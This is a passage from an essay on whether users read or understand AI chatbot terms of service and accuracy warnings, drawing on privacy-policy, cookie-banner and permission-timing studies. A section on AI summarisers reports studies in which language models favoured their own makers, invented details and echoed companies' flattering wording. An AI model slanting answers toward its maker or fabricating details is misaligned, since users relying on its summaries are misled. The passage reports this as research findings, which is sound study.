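That comes to 40 minutes a day. The estimate depends on how many sites people visit. Dark Reading's *Research paper seeks to quantify loss of time spent reading confusing, overwritten privacy policies* gives McDonald and Cranor's range as 16 to 444 hours a year, based on 119 to 2,220 sites. Skimming would take 6 to 215 hours. These figures cover only privacy policies, so reading the terms as well would take longer. Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, reports that Cranor, who reads privacy policies for a living, told her university she doesn't spend 244 hours a year on them.

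The total explains why nobody reads everything, but it doesn't explain well why people skip a particular document. Most people use only a few chatbots. If each one's terms took 16 minutes to read, like NameDrop's, someone who used three could read them all in 48 minutes. A better explanation is that people gain very little from reading any single contract. Bakos and colleagues mention two reasons other scholars have given: the events a contract provides for are unlikely to happen, and a customer who dislikes a term can't change it.

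Reading terms is worthwhile only if the chance of learning something useful, multiplied by its value, exceeds the value of the time spent. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, 16 minutes of reading costs about $5.33. If they have a 1 in 100 chance of finding something that changes what they do, the discovery has to be worth more than $533 on average. Readers do seem to find little they can use. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that people who read a software licence were equally likely to buy the program however one-sided the licence was.

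Even a cautious person could reasonably spend the 16 minutes checking an answer with a pharmacist instead of reading an AI company's terms. The best argument for reading them is that a warning that prevented a medical emergency would be worth far more than $533. That argument is fairly weak, because users can't tell before opening the document whether it contains such a warning, and those who do read it learn little beyond what the label under the chat box already says.

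### Whether readers understand the text

*The Duty to Read the Unreadable* (Benoliel and Becher, 2019) measured the readability of the sign-up contracts on 500 of the most popular US websites. On average, the contracts were about as hard to read as articles in academic journals. A reader needs more than 14 years of education to follow them, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *University study finds online consumer contracts too complex*, although the usual advice is to write for an eighth grader, aged about 13 or 14. ABA Journal's *99% of website sign-up contracts are unreadable, study finds* reports that 498 of the 500 missed the recommended score.

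These scores are cruder than they sound. As a review of the article on Jotwell points out, both of the tests that Benoliel and Becher used measure only the length of sentences and the number of syllables in words. One of them, the Flesch-Kincaid test, gives a school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A text with a bad readability score is usually hard to read, but people may also fail to understand a text with a good one. The sentence "You will hold us harmless" has five words and six syllables, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × 1.2 − 15.59, or about 0.5. By this measure, a child in the first year of school could read it. In a contract, it means that the user may have to cover the company's losses if their use of the product leads to a claim, which many adults would not guess.

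The warning that output may be inaccurate is easier to read than most of the terms around it. The sentences quoted earlier from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are in fairly ordinary English, and people who reached them would probably understand the main point, but finding them is harder. *Why a New Deal Must Address the Readability of U.S. Consumer Contracts* reports that leading American companies write their terms at college level, and that the clauses limiting customers' rights are even harder to read. Those clauses include warranty disclaimers, and OpenAI put its capitalised warning about relying on output inside such a disclaimer.

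Even readers who follow every word of terms about data can disagree about what the company may do. For *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues asked privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and ordinary users the same questions about the same privacy policies. The groups agreed about some practices but interpreted others differently, especially the sharing of data, and people within each group disagreed too. Reidenberg and colleagues blame ambiguous wording, in a passage that Waldman (2018) cites as evidence that privacy policies are confusing. They conclude that the policies may mislead the public and that courts could consider some of them unfair and deceptive.

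If experts disagree about a clause, researchers can't simply mark ordinary readers right or wrong. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a related point about software that interprets privacy policies in *Taking disagreements into consideration*. Developers usually train this software on the interpretation that most human annotators share, and so overlook how often annotators differ. AI companies' data terms have exceptions that seem likely to cause such disagreements. For example, a user who opts out of training at Anthropic might not expect the company to still train on conversations the user rates.

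In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested the drafting techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend for simplifying privacy notices, along with boxes that warned people about the terms they would least expect. They planned to measure both how well people understood the notice and how willing they were to reveal personal information, according to the abstract of an earlier draft in barnoldlaw's *Privacy Boilerplate* (2015). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016) quotes their conclusion that no technique improved people's knowledge or changed their behaviour.

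Ben-Shahar and Chilton circulated their paper to colleagues before collecting any data, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. This made it harder for them to adjust the analysis to suit the results. They anticipated that sceptics might suspect Ben-Shahar of finding what he expected, because he had already co-written the book *More Than You Wanted to Know: The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*.

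The unchanged behaviour doesn't show that simplification failed, since a person who fully understands a privacy notice may still be happy to share the information. The lack of any improvement in knowledge is stronger evidence against simplification. It also counts against the standard warning box that Ayres and Schwartz proposed for unexpected terms, at least as a way of informing people.

By contrast, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension online contractual terms technical report*, which describes experiments for the British government, found that better presentation can improve understanding. The results probably differ partly because the two teams changed different things and tested different documents, though their participants may also have paid different amounts of attention. It seems safest to conclude that clear presentation can help people who are reading,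 but that simplifying a text doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn more from it.

### One million users

Putting these findings into the chain formula from the first section gives an estimate of how many people a buried warning would inform. Suppose one million people sign up for a chatbot and open the terms as often as the buyers in Marotta-Wurgler's study who had to click "I agree". No study described here gives rates for the later steps for a warning about AI, so the calculation keeps the invented rates from the first section: 50% for reading the warning, 60% for understanding it and 30% for recalling it when needed.

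1,000,000 × 0.0146 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 1,314 users

The calculation stops at recall, so it doesn't estimate how many of those 1,314 people act on the warning. The table shows how the number changes under other assumptions. Its fourth row uses an opening rate of about 20%, the highest in the Behavioural Insights Team's experiments, where the lowest was under 1%.

| Assumption | Open the terms | Read the warning | Understand it | Recall it when needed |
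|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening rate of buyers who had to click "I agree" (1.46%) | 14,600 | 7,300 | 4,380 | 1,314 |
| The same, with a perfectly clear warning | 14,600 | 7,300 | 7,300 | 2,190 |
| Opening rate of software buyers in the original study (0.17%) | 1,700 | 850 | 510 | 153 |
| Highest opening rate in the British experiments (20%) | 200,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 18,000 |
| Everyone sees the terms, but only 5% read as far as the warning | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 |

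Making the text perfectly clear adds 876 users, fewer than one in 1,000 of those who signed up. Even if all three invented rates were 100%, the warning would reach only the 14,600 people who opened the terms. The opening rate matters most because it has the most room to rise. Raising it from 1.46% to 100% would multiply the result by 68 if nothing else changed, while perfect recall would multiply it by 3.3, perfect reading by 2 and perfect understanding by 1.7. In practice, people would read less of a text they had not chosen to open. The last row includes this drop, which removes most of the gain from showing the text to everyone.

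## Whether others can read the terms on users' behalf

Even if only about one new user in a thousand takes in a warning from the terms, the terms might still help the rest if somebody else reads them. Shoppers who compare contracts could push companies to improve them for everyone. Journalists and regulators could use the text as a record of what a company promised or admitted. An adviser, human or machine, could pass the warning on to the person who needs it, and only this last kind of help informs the user.

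### A few careful shoppers

The informed-minority theory holds that the few customers who read terms can discipline a seller on everyone's behalf. *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979) is its classic statement. The paper argues that lawmakers should ask whether enough customers compare sellers to keep the market competitive, rather than whether the typical consumer is informed. In mass sales, a company can't cheaply tell careful customers from careless ones or write a separate contract for each group, so it offers everyone the deal it needs to win the careful ones.

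Their worked example is a market for clothes dryers. Each dryer costs the dealer $200, and the dealer needs another $200 per dryer to cover fixed costs, so the competitive price is $400. Customers will pay at most $500. A dealer who raises the price to $500 loses everyone who also visits another shop and keeps everyone who doesn't. The margin over the cost of the dryer rises from $200 to $300, so the increase pays only if the dealer keeps more than two-thirds of its customers. To hold the price down, the share of customers who compare must be at least:

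1 − fixed cost per unit ÷ (highest acceptable price − variable cost per unit) = 1 − 200 ÷ (500 − 200) = 1/3

Schwartz and Wilde cite a survey in which 35% of people buying major appliances visited two or more stores. On these figures, the market could be competitive even though almost two-thirds of buyers knew only the price they paid.

The result doesn't carry over easily to fine print. Schwartz and Wilde point out that people who compare prices may ignore contracts, which take more effort to evaluate. For an obscurely worded term in small print, they would presume that sellers were exploiting buyers' ignorance unless at least two-thirds of comparison shoppers paid attention to terms. In the browsing records, at most 1.46% of buyers opened the licence.

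So few readers can do little to deter a company from adding harsh terms. Suppose a chatbot company earns $10 a year from each user, and everyone who reads its terms will leave if it adds a harsh clause. If a third of users read the terms, the clause is worth adding only if it brings in more than $5 extra a year from each remaining user. If 1.46% read them, it has to bring in only about 15 cents extra.

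In NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print*, Marotta-Wurgler said she also compared more than 500 software contracts and found that those customers could see only after buying were no worse than those available beforehand. If customers who read contracts had been pushing sellers to offer better terms, the contracts available before purchase should have been better. She concluded that the informed-minority argument fails in this market, though it might hold in others.

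A reader who dislikes one AI company's terms also has few better ones to switch to. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood in November 2025. None of the six gave any assurance of accuracy, and all made users liable for the output. The terms differed more on other points. For example, only Copilot's indicated that conversations might be used for advertising, and only DeepSeek's let users train their own models on its output.

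Similar terms don't prove that competition has failed. Schwartz and Wilde acknowledge that closely bunched prices can be a sign of either competition or near-monopoly, and the same is true of similar terms. Perhaps no company can afford to guarantee a chatbot's answers. But so few people read the terms that it is hard to see how users' preferences could have produced them.

Car warranties may be the theory's best support. In the late 1950s, the standard American car warranty was written in fine print and obscure legal language, yet manufacturers began competing on its coverage in the 1960s. AI companies could likewise start competing on liability or data use. A warning about false answers is different, because deleting it would not make the answers better. Competition would have to improve the product itself, and Schwartz and Wilde note that no model of this kind covered qualities that buyers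 can't judge even after use, such as whether a car repair was necessary. Users often can't judge medical advice even after following it. Even where competition does improve the terms, it protects users who don't read them without informing those users of the risks.

### Volunteers, journalists and regulators

A reader who publicizes a clause can have more influence than thousands who quietly switch to another product. Microsoft's terms said Copilot was for entertainment purposes, and the company promised to change that clause only after people mocked it on social media.

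Terms of Service; Didn't Read, a volunteer project founded in 2012, tries to make this sort of reading systematic. *Automated Detection and Analysis of Data Practices Using A Real-World Corpus* (2024) describes the procedure. A volunteer matches a passage to a ready-made statement, such as "You cannot delete your content from this service", and a moderator accepts or rejects the match. Once moderators have approved enough matches, the service gets a letter grade from A to E. *Identifying Terms and Conditions Important to Consumers using Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the work is slow because each volunteer has to read the whole document, highlight the important sentences and explain the choice.

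The statements are useful. *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) found that people generally understood them well, though some concepts confused participants. A grade leaves out much more than the statements do. The rating site Terms.Law gives Anthropic 72 points (a B), OpenAI 55 (a C+) and Google's Gemini 48 (a C) for terms and privacy, and describes the scores as opinion-based. The scores may help someone decide where to put confidential documents, but they don't measure whether an answer about a swollen leg is reliable, so a user who took the B as a mark for reliability would be worse informed than before.

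Expert readers also have trouble with the terms. Pandit and colleagues had two people read each company's terms with the same list of questions, and the pairs' answers differed in 86 places. In about two-thirds of these, one reader reported something the other had not. The link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page on every device and browser the team used.

Written terms are also a record that outsiders can hold against a company, even if no customer has opened them. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms must state their reasons when they remove content, and a public database collects these statements. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), Eßer and Spanakis matched TikTok's statements to the relevant clauses of its terms. They annotated 100 statements and found that both the reasons and the clauses were often broad, with many catch-all phrases. Vague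 terms are hard to use against a company. For example, "Output may not always be accurate" is consistent with one false answer in ten thousand and with one in three, so no number of errors could show that the company had misdescribed its product.

Regulators can do more with clauses that assign responsibility. European law treats a term as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues argue that AI companies' terms may meet that test, because they make users responsible for output when users can't control how it is produced. A regulator who agreed could have the clause removed even if no user had read it. Users would benefit, but they wouldn't know any more about the chatbot's errors.

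### AI systems that read the terms

An AI system can read a long contract in seconds and answer questions about it, which removes most of the labour that limits volunteers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on privacy policies. The models did better than older specialised software on almost every task. When they labelled what data companies collect and share, 82% to 91% of their labels matched those of human experts.

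However, the models found only about 71% of the items that the experts had labelled. Not all of the misses are errors, since experts who label such policies disagree with one another at similar rates. Still, someone who relies on a summary can't see what it leaves out. The models were worse at spotting contradictions within a policy. Of the roughly 120 they reported, 18 were real. Only 9% of GPT-5.2's reports were correct when the request was short and simple, as an ordinary user's might be, compared with 26% when the request defined what counts as a contradiction.

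Errors in answers to direct questions can matter more. Dewri (2025), in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, asked an older model, GPT-4o, whether people could opt out of data collection by the engineering association IEEE. The model said yes, but the policy only let them edit their data and unsubscribe from messages. When asked about the right to have data erased, the model left out the legal exceptions until Dewri added the words "Provide a comprehensive answer." These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occur. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) reports that, of 368 chatbot answers, 5 contained invented details, including an external audit that the policy didn't specify, and 12 repeated the company's flattering language.

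*Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) compared human answers with a model's and found that people who read long policies also overlook things. An AI summary that misses a quarter of the document is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise read nothing. The tests all concern privacy policies, and a plain warning that answers may be wrong is probably easier to extract than a list of data-sharing partners.

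Getting users to ask about the terms is harder, because a user who wonders what they say about medical advice already suspects that there is something to know. Browser extensions can partly solve this problem by grading terms as people sign up. One of them, TOS Report Card, uses Claude to produce its grades. Like the terms it summarises, it gives users a general warning, recommending that they double-check "anything important to you" in its summaries.

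If such a tool graded Anthropic's terms, Claude would be assessing its own maker. No test described here covers that situation, but Finke and Casper (2026) studied a similar one in *Corporate Loyalty*. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own makers. The effect ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI, on a scale where 1 would mean wholly favourable to the maker and wholly unfavourable to everyone else. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such effect.

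At the four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest models showed the least. This may be a real improvement, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that two recent GPT models did not favour OpenAI in a forecasting task, but *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models preferred whichever company they had been told they belonged to, even when this was false. Most chatbots are told who made them, so they may be more biased than the same models without that information.

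The bias might be smaller for terms than for scandals, since a liability clause invites less spin. But a summary can favour a company by leaving things out, and omissions are common enough in ordinary summaries that a slant, deliberate or accidental, would be hard to notice. Users can reduce the risk by asking for the exact wording of each clause and putting the same question to a rival company's model, but few will do this before asking a routine question, such as one about a headache.

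### Professional buyers

Companies that buy AI services are much more likely than individual users to have someone who reads the contract. Schwartz and Wilde observed in 1979 that many firms employ buying specialists, and for that reason thought business markets needed less attention. A large customer may also be able to negotiate the terms, unlike a person clicking "I agree".

Business customers get some better terms. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI agrees to cover businesses that use its programming interface against claims that output infringes someone's intellectual property, with some exceptions. The consumer terms that Pandit and colleagues examined make the user responsible for such claims. The lawyers' gains can't be expected to spread to everyone, because the theory depends on sellers being unable to separate careful customers from the rest. OpenAI separates them by giving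 businesses and developers different terms from its *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover individuals.

Staff also don't learn what the terms say just because their company's lawyers have read them. A hospital's lawyer may know that the supplier disclaims accuracy, while the nurse who types in a question has never seen the contract. The hospital has to turn the clause into an instruction, such as checking every dose against an approved reference, and repeat it where the nurses work. An employer has the authority to do this and a reason to, since it may have to pay for a mistake. Winters, asking from home, had no one in that position to warn him.

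### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), argue against the whole practice of requiring companies to give people information for their decisions. Lawmakers like these requirements because they cost the state little and seem to respect choice. But they work only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people notice, understand and use it. Disclosures tend to be too long, and there are far too many of them. Shortening them doesn't solve the problem, in their view, because the subject remains complex. Most people want advice rather than data. Worse, a disclosure rule can make a problem look solved and take the place of better regulation.

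AI companies write their accuracy warnings mostly to protect themselves, so repealing a mandate wouldn't remove the warnings. The criticism still applies to the belief that publishing a warning deals with the risk.

One reply to the critics is that counting how many buyers understand a disclosure is a poor test when the disclosure is meant to make sellers improve their products. Richard Craswell made this argument in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013). Restaurant hygiene grades are an example. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that prominent grades improved hygiene and drew customers to cleaner restaurants. It also cites evidence that public report cards in healthcare led providers to select their patients. A grade can push a restaurant to clean its kitchen because a dirty kitchen lowers the grade, but a clause saying that answers may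 be wrong stays the same whether the model improves or gets worse.

Another reply is that short, specific information can help users when they choose, and Erlei and colleagues tested this for AI. Participants made a series of decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could hand each one to any of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants saw each system's accuracy score, and others saw no information about quality. The score helped people avoid the poor systems. This benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but it was smaller when they dominated the market.

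One group, in a market full of poor systems, saw each system's accuracy score and a second score for the quality of its data. They avoided the bad systems but still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did about 20% worse than if they had delegated every decision. Unlike terms of service, the accuracy scores differed from one system to the next, and people saw them while choosing. Even so, an average score helps people choose a system more than it helps them judge a single answer.

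## What cookie banners show about notices people cannot avoid

In the estimate for one million users, the largest gain came from getting everyone to see the warning. European websites already try something similar with cookies, the small files they store on visitors' devices to remember logins or track their activity online. A banner or pop-up asks for permission when visitors arrive, so they can learn of the request without opening a document. Those who respond usually do so within seconds, and many misunderstand what they have agreed to.

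### What European law asks for

The EU's ePrivacy Directive, as amended in 2009, requires websites to inform visitors clearly and get their consent before storing cookies that are not strictly necessary. The General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since May 2018, defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". In October 2019, in a dispute between German consumer organisations and the company Planet49, the EU's Court of Justice held that a box ticked in advance, which visitors had to untick to refuse, did not produce valid consent (Etteldorf, 2019, *Court of Justice of the European Union*). The ruling, *Planet49* (2019), also requires websites to tell visitors how long the cookies will operate and whether third parties may have access to them.

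The law thus requires both a deliberate action and an informed person. A website can record the click, but it has no such record of what the visitor understood. *It doesn't tell me anything about how my data is used* (2023) reports that many studies have found that websites just assume that visitors are informed.

Many websites failed to meet even the consent requirements that are easy to check. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined the consent pop-ups of 680 popular British websites in September 2019. Only 11.8% met all three of the study's minimum conditions: visitors had to consent by a clear action, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box could start ticked. Half had no button for rejecting everything, and 56.2% ticked optional boxes in advance. Compliance may have improved since, because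 regulators have begun to fine companies for such designs.

### What decides the click

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran three experiments on a German shopping website with 82,890 visitors, ordinary customers who did not know at first that they were in a study. In the first experiment, a notice with "Accept" and "Decline" buttons appeared in one of six places on the screen. The notice got a response from 37.1% of visitors when it was in the bottom left corner, but only 2.9% when it was a bar across the top. Utz and colleagues suggest that the corner notice covered the text people had come to read, while the bar covered only the site's header. If so, people responded because the notice blocked what they were reading.

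The second experiment compared nine notices. Two of them listed the same categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a tick-box for each. In one version the optional boxes started empty, and in the other they started ticked. Similar numbers of visitors accepted or refused everything in the two versions (1,239 and 1,380), but the recorded choices were almost opposite:

Boxes empty: 0.16% of 1,239 = 2 people accepted everything

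Boxes ticked: 83.55% of 1,380 = 1,153 people accepted everything

The website showed visitors the versions in rotation, so the two groups are very unlikely to have differed that much in their views about privacy. Most people apparently pressed the button and left the boxes as they were. Cookiebot, which supplies consent notices, gave the researchers records from 2,000 other websites that showed a similar gap, 5.59% against 98.84%. Those sites had chosen their own designs, so the comparison is less controlled, but it suggests that the German shop was not unusual.

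For a second study, Nouwens and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups into their everyday browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the pop-up's first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The researchers also compared pop-ups that blocked the webpage with banners that did not. Participants ignored the banners much more often, but those who responded made the same choices with either design.

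The sample of forty participants was small, and most were young and university-educated. Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, tested a similar change on 3,947 people in France, at the request of the French data protection authority. Participants looked up product facts on three invented shopping websites. On the first two sites they saw one of six banners, and on the third everyone saw a neutral one. All the banners had the same explanatory text and differed only in their buttons.

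| Banner on the first two sites | Refused or customised on the first site | Refused or customised on the third site | Satisfied with their first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: matching "accept" and "decline" buttons | 17% | 19% | 54% |
| "Decline" available only on a second page | 4% | 10% | 44% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | No clear change | 55% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 34% | 30% | 58% |
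| Traffic-light colours and warning symbols | 38% | 27% | 64% |
| Buttons that mention tracking | 47% | 36% | 64% |

Moving "decline" to a second page cut refusals by about three-quarters. Highlighting "accept" made no difference, perhaps because people already accept by habit. Half of those who accepted gave habit as a reason.

The third site shows that earlier banners can affect how people respond to a fair one. People who had twice seen a banner without a "decline" button on its first page refused about half as often as those who had seen neutral banners all along. The experiment took about seven minutes on average, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. But it suggests that even when a company's notice is well designed, notices people have seen elsewhere may shape their answers.

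### What people understand

Visitors to the German shop took a median of 7 to 8 seconds to submit a choice on the notices that listed categories or individual companies. Someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about 33 words in 8 seconds, while the category notice has about 45 words in English translation, not counting the tick-boxes. Adding a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect on how many people responded.

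Much of the required information is not on the first page of a notice. Among the British pop-ups that listed the third parties receiving data, the median number listed was 315. Where a site also described them, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or about 32 minutes of reading. In the American experiment, users stayed on the first page in 93.1% of interactions. Even a notice that everyone sees can therefore bury information on later pages, which people open about as rarely as they open terms of service in a study.

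Utz and colleagues asked visitors what they thought would happen if they clicked "Decline". Of the 94 who answered, 28 expected to lose access to the website and another 17 expected parts of it to stop working. Twelve thought the site would carry on as if they had accepted. Only four explicitly said they would be able to use the site. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the people who could have taken the survey did so, so the proportions are unreliable, but those who did were interested enough to answer questions about cookies.

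The French participants were more representative of the public. After seeing three banners, 61% knew that companies use cookies to personalise advertising, but only 48% knew that they may sell the data. Fifteen percent believed that cookies could listen to what they said. Everyone in these experiments saw some kind of notice, so the results can't show how much people learned from it, but they do show that people still had large gaps in their knowledge after years of clicking on banners.

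### Whether people choose what they want

Someone could know little about cookies and still end up with the settings they prefer. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, tested whether design prevents this. They asked 150 students, mostly first-year computer scientists in Austria and Germany, to search for a flight on a mock website. A pop-up listed three purposes for cookies, each with an unticked box. One group also saw a bright yellow "Select all and confirm" button, which accepted all three purposes whatever the student had ticked.

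In the yellow-button group, 54% accepted everything, compared with 23% of the control group. Only 73.5% of the yellow-button group recalled their choices correctly, compared with 90% of the control group. When the researchers told the yellow-button group what they had accepted, their average regret rose from 2.30 to 2.69 on a five-point scale, while the control group's barely changed. That is still mild regret, but those who had pressed the yellow button averaged 3.20. The pop-up confused some students even without the yellow button. Among students in all groups who had agreed to at least one purpose, only 32% said they had known that they could refuse everything.

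In France, 31% of participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data online in any way, but only 17% of those who saw the neutral banner, which had the matching buttons that the French regulator recommends, refused or customised cookies. Even if everyone who refused or customised belonged to the uncomfortable 31%, 14 people in every 100 would still have accepted cookies despite saying they did not want to share their data.

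Bielova and colleagues point out that the three banners designed to encourage reflection brought refusals close to the level people's stated preferences would predict. I read less into this than they do. Highlighting "decline" doubled refusals without giving anyone new information, so it probably worked on some people in the same way that ticked boxes work on others. The total number of refusals may therefore match people's preferences even though some individuals chose against their own. Satisfaction is better evidence because each participant judged their own choice. It rose, but even the best designs left more than a third of people dissatisfied or indifferent.

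The banner that mentioned tracking is the most likely to have informed people. Its buttons read "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked". Participants spent 5.7 seconds on it, compared with 4.1 on the neutral banner, and 71% said they declined in order not to be tracked, though they may partly have been repeating the words on the button. "Tracked" is also an unflattering description of a practice that some people accept willingly, and participants who saw this banner were less likely to think that it presented the options with their interests in mind.

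### Consent fatigue and the European reform

Consent fatigue is weariness with repeated requests, which leads people to click whatever makes the notice go away. In the German survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on a notice said they did so because the notice annoyed them, while 11 wanted to protect their privacy. Participants in the American experiment also complained about how often the pop-ups appeared. But none of these experiments varied the number of notices people saw, so they can't separate fatigue from a lack of interest in cookies.

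The European Commission proposed changing the cookie rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the package is meant to cut compliance costs for businesses. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* describes the cookie proposal as an attempt to reduce the number of banners. Fewer banners would relieve consent fatigue but would not necessarily leave visitors better informed about the cookies that remain.

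Under Article 88b of the proposal, automatic signals would have carried people's choices to websites. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, wrote that this could free the European internet of cookie banners. Machuletz and Böhme had recommended a similar standard that would let software settle privacy preferences without asking each time. Of the French participants, 62% said they would use something like it. The Council, which represents the member states, removed the article in June 2026 after heavy lobbying. Nineteen groups have asked the EU to restore it, according to Rijo (2026) in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*.

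The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that the Council's text would exempt some cookies from consent and make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that the text places no duty on browsers. The reform is not yet law. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and that its political groups were still far apart in early October. The two institutions then have to negotiate a common text.

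### What carries over to AI

The cookie experiments apply most directly when AI companies ask for permission to use data. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up about training on conversations was a similar consent screen. The experiments suggest that people's answers to such screens depend heavily on which option is preselected and how hard it is to refuse. The answers are therefore weak evidence of how many people understood what they were allowing.

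People would probably react similarly to a pop-up warning that a chatbot can be wrong. It would delay the answer they came for, and many would click whatever removed it. The company would also control the warning's wording, colours and position. A website that earns money from tracking has a reason to make "accept" the easy choice, and a company that wants people to keep using its chatbot has some reason to make warnings easy to dismiss. If Winters had clicked "I understand" when he signed up for ChatGPT, the click would have shown that he wanted to start using it, but not what he knew about its medical advice.

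Cookies are an easier problem than AI answers in one way, because a visitor chooses once per website, at least until the site asks again, and a good default can protect someone who reads nothing. If the consent boxes start empty and the visitor clicks without looking, the site has no permission to set optional cookies. A chatbot user has to judge each answer, and no default setting can determine whether a reassuring reply about groin pain is right.

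AI warnings may have one advantage over cookie banners, because they can concern something the user already cares about. Someone asking about a medicine wants the answer to be correct, whereas cookies have little to do with the article or product that brought someone to a website. The French buttons about tracking also give some support to the advice that warnings should name a consequence. But visitors usually lose very little by refusing cookies, so a banner that puts too many people off does limited harm, whereas a chatbot warning that did the same would lead to underreliance.

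## How timing and repetition change the effect of a warning

Cookie banners ask for a decision before visitors have read anything on the site, whereas a just-in-time warning appears when a person is about to take the risk. Florian Schaub, then a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that telling smartphone users an app is trying to read their contact list works better than telling them at installation that it will need to (Spice, 2016, *Better Design Improves Understanding of Online Privacy Notices*).

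A just-in-time warning concerns a choice people are making now, and it can offer them something else to do, such as leaving the website or phoning a pharmacist. It also removes two steps from the chain formula in the first section, opening a document and recalling it later. With that section's invented rates for the remaining steps, the result is:

0.5 (read) × 0.6 (understand) × 0.5 (act) = 0.15

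The warning would work for 150 users in 1,000 instead of about 2. The actual gain would be smaller, because people read less of a text they didn't choose to open. They also pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation.

### Warnings that come too early

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. Permissions are the data and functions an app may use, such as text messages or the camera. Users could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 choose and install apps on their own phones.

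In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they downloaded an app. In the observed group, the researchers could classify the attention of 24 people. Of these, 4 looked at the permissions list, 10 knew about it but didn't look, and 10 didn't know it existed. Two of the people who didn't know about the list remembered accepting something on the permissions page but took it for legal terms of use, which they never read.

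Few people understood the list of permissions. Only 2.6% of survey respondents answered all three questions about permissions correctly. The marking was strict, since respondents had to choose every correct option and no wrong ones, and 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Poor labelling probably caused some of the mistakes. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card. People who said they had looked at permissions scored 30%, and the rest scored 19%. The list did help some people, since a fifth of the observed group could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

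Rebecca Balebako and colleagues (2015) tested timing more directly by having participants install and play a history quiz app, either on their own phones or in a simulated version in a web survey. The researchers showed the app's privacy notice in the app store, when the app started, during the game or after it. After a distraction or delay, they asked participants what the notice had said. People who had seen it during the game recalled significantly more than those who had seen it in the store. Redesigning the store notice improved recall, but moving it into the game worked better. The experiment measured only what people remembered, so it can't show whether they would have acted on it.

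The gap for Winters was thirteen months, but even a much shorter one can matter. *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment by Adjerid and colleagues in which a 15-second delay between a simple, readable privacy notice and the choice it concerned could undo the notice's effect.

### When an explanation matters more than timing

Since late 2015, Android apps have asked for sensitive permissions while they are running. Developers can ask as soon as the app opens or wait until the user reaches a feature that needs the permission, and they can add an explanation. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) compared these options using 30 mock apps, each in four versions. In the study, 473 people used some of the apps and then rated how well informed they had felt when deciding whether to grant permissions.

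People granted 74% of requests that came at launch without an explanation, and 92% of those that came in context with one. Their ratings of how informed they felt followed a different pattern. Compared with an unexplained request at launch, the changes were:

In context, no explanation: +0.30 points
At launch, with an explanation: +0.66 points
In context, with an explanation: 0.30 + 0.66 − 0.37 = +0.59 points

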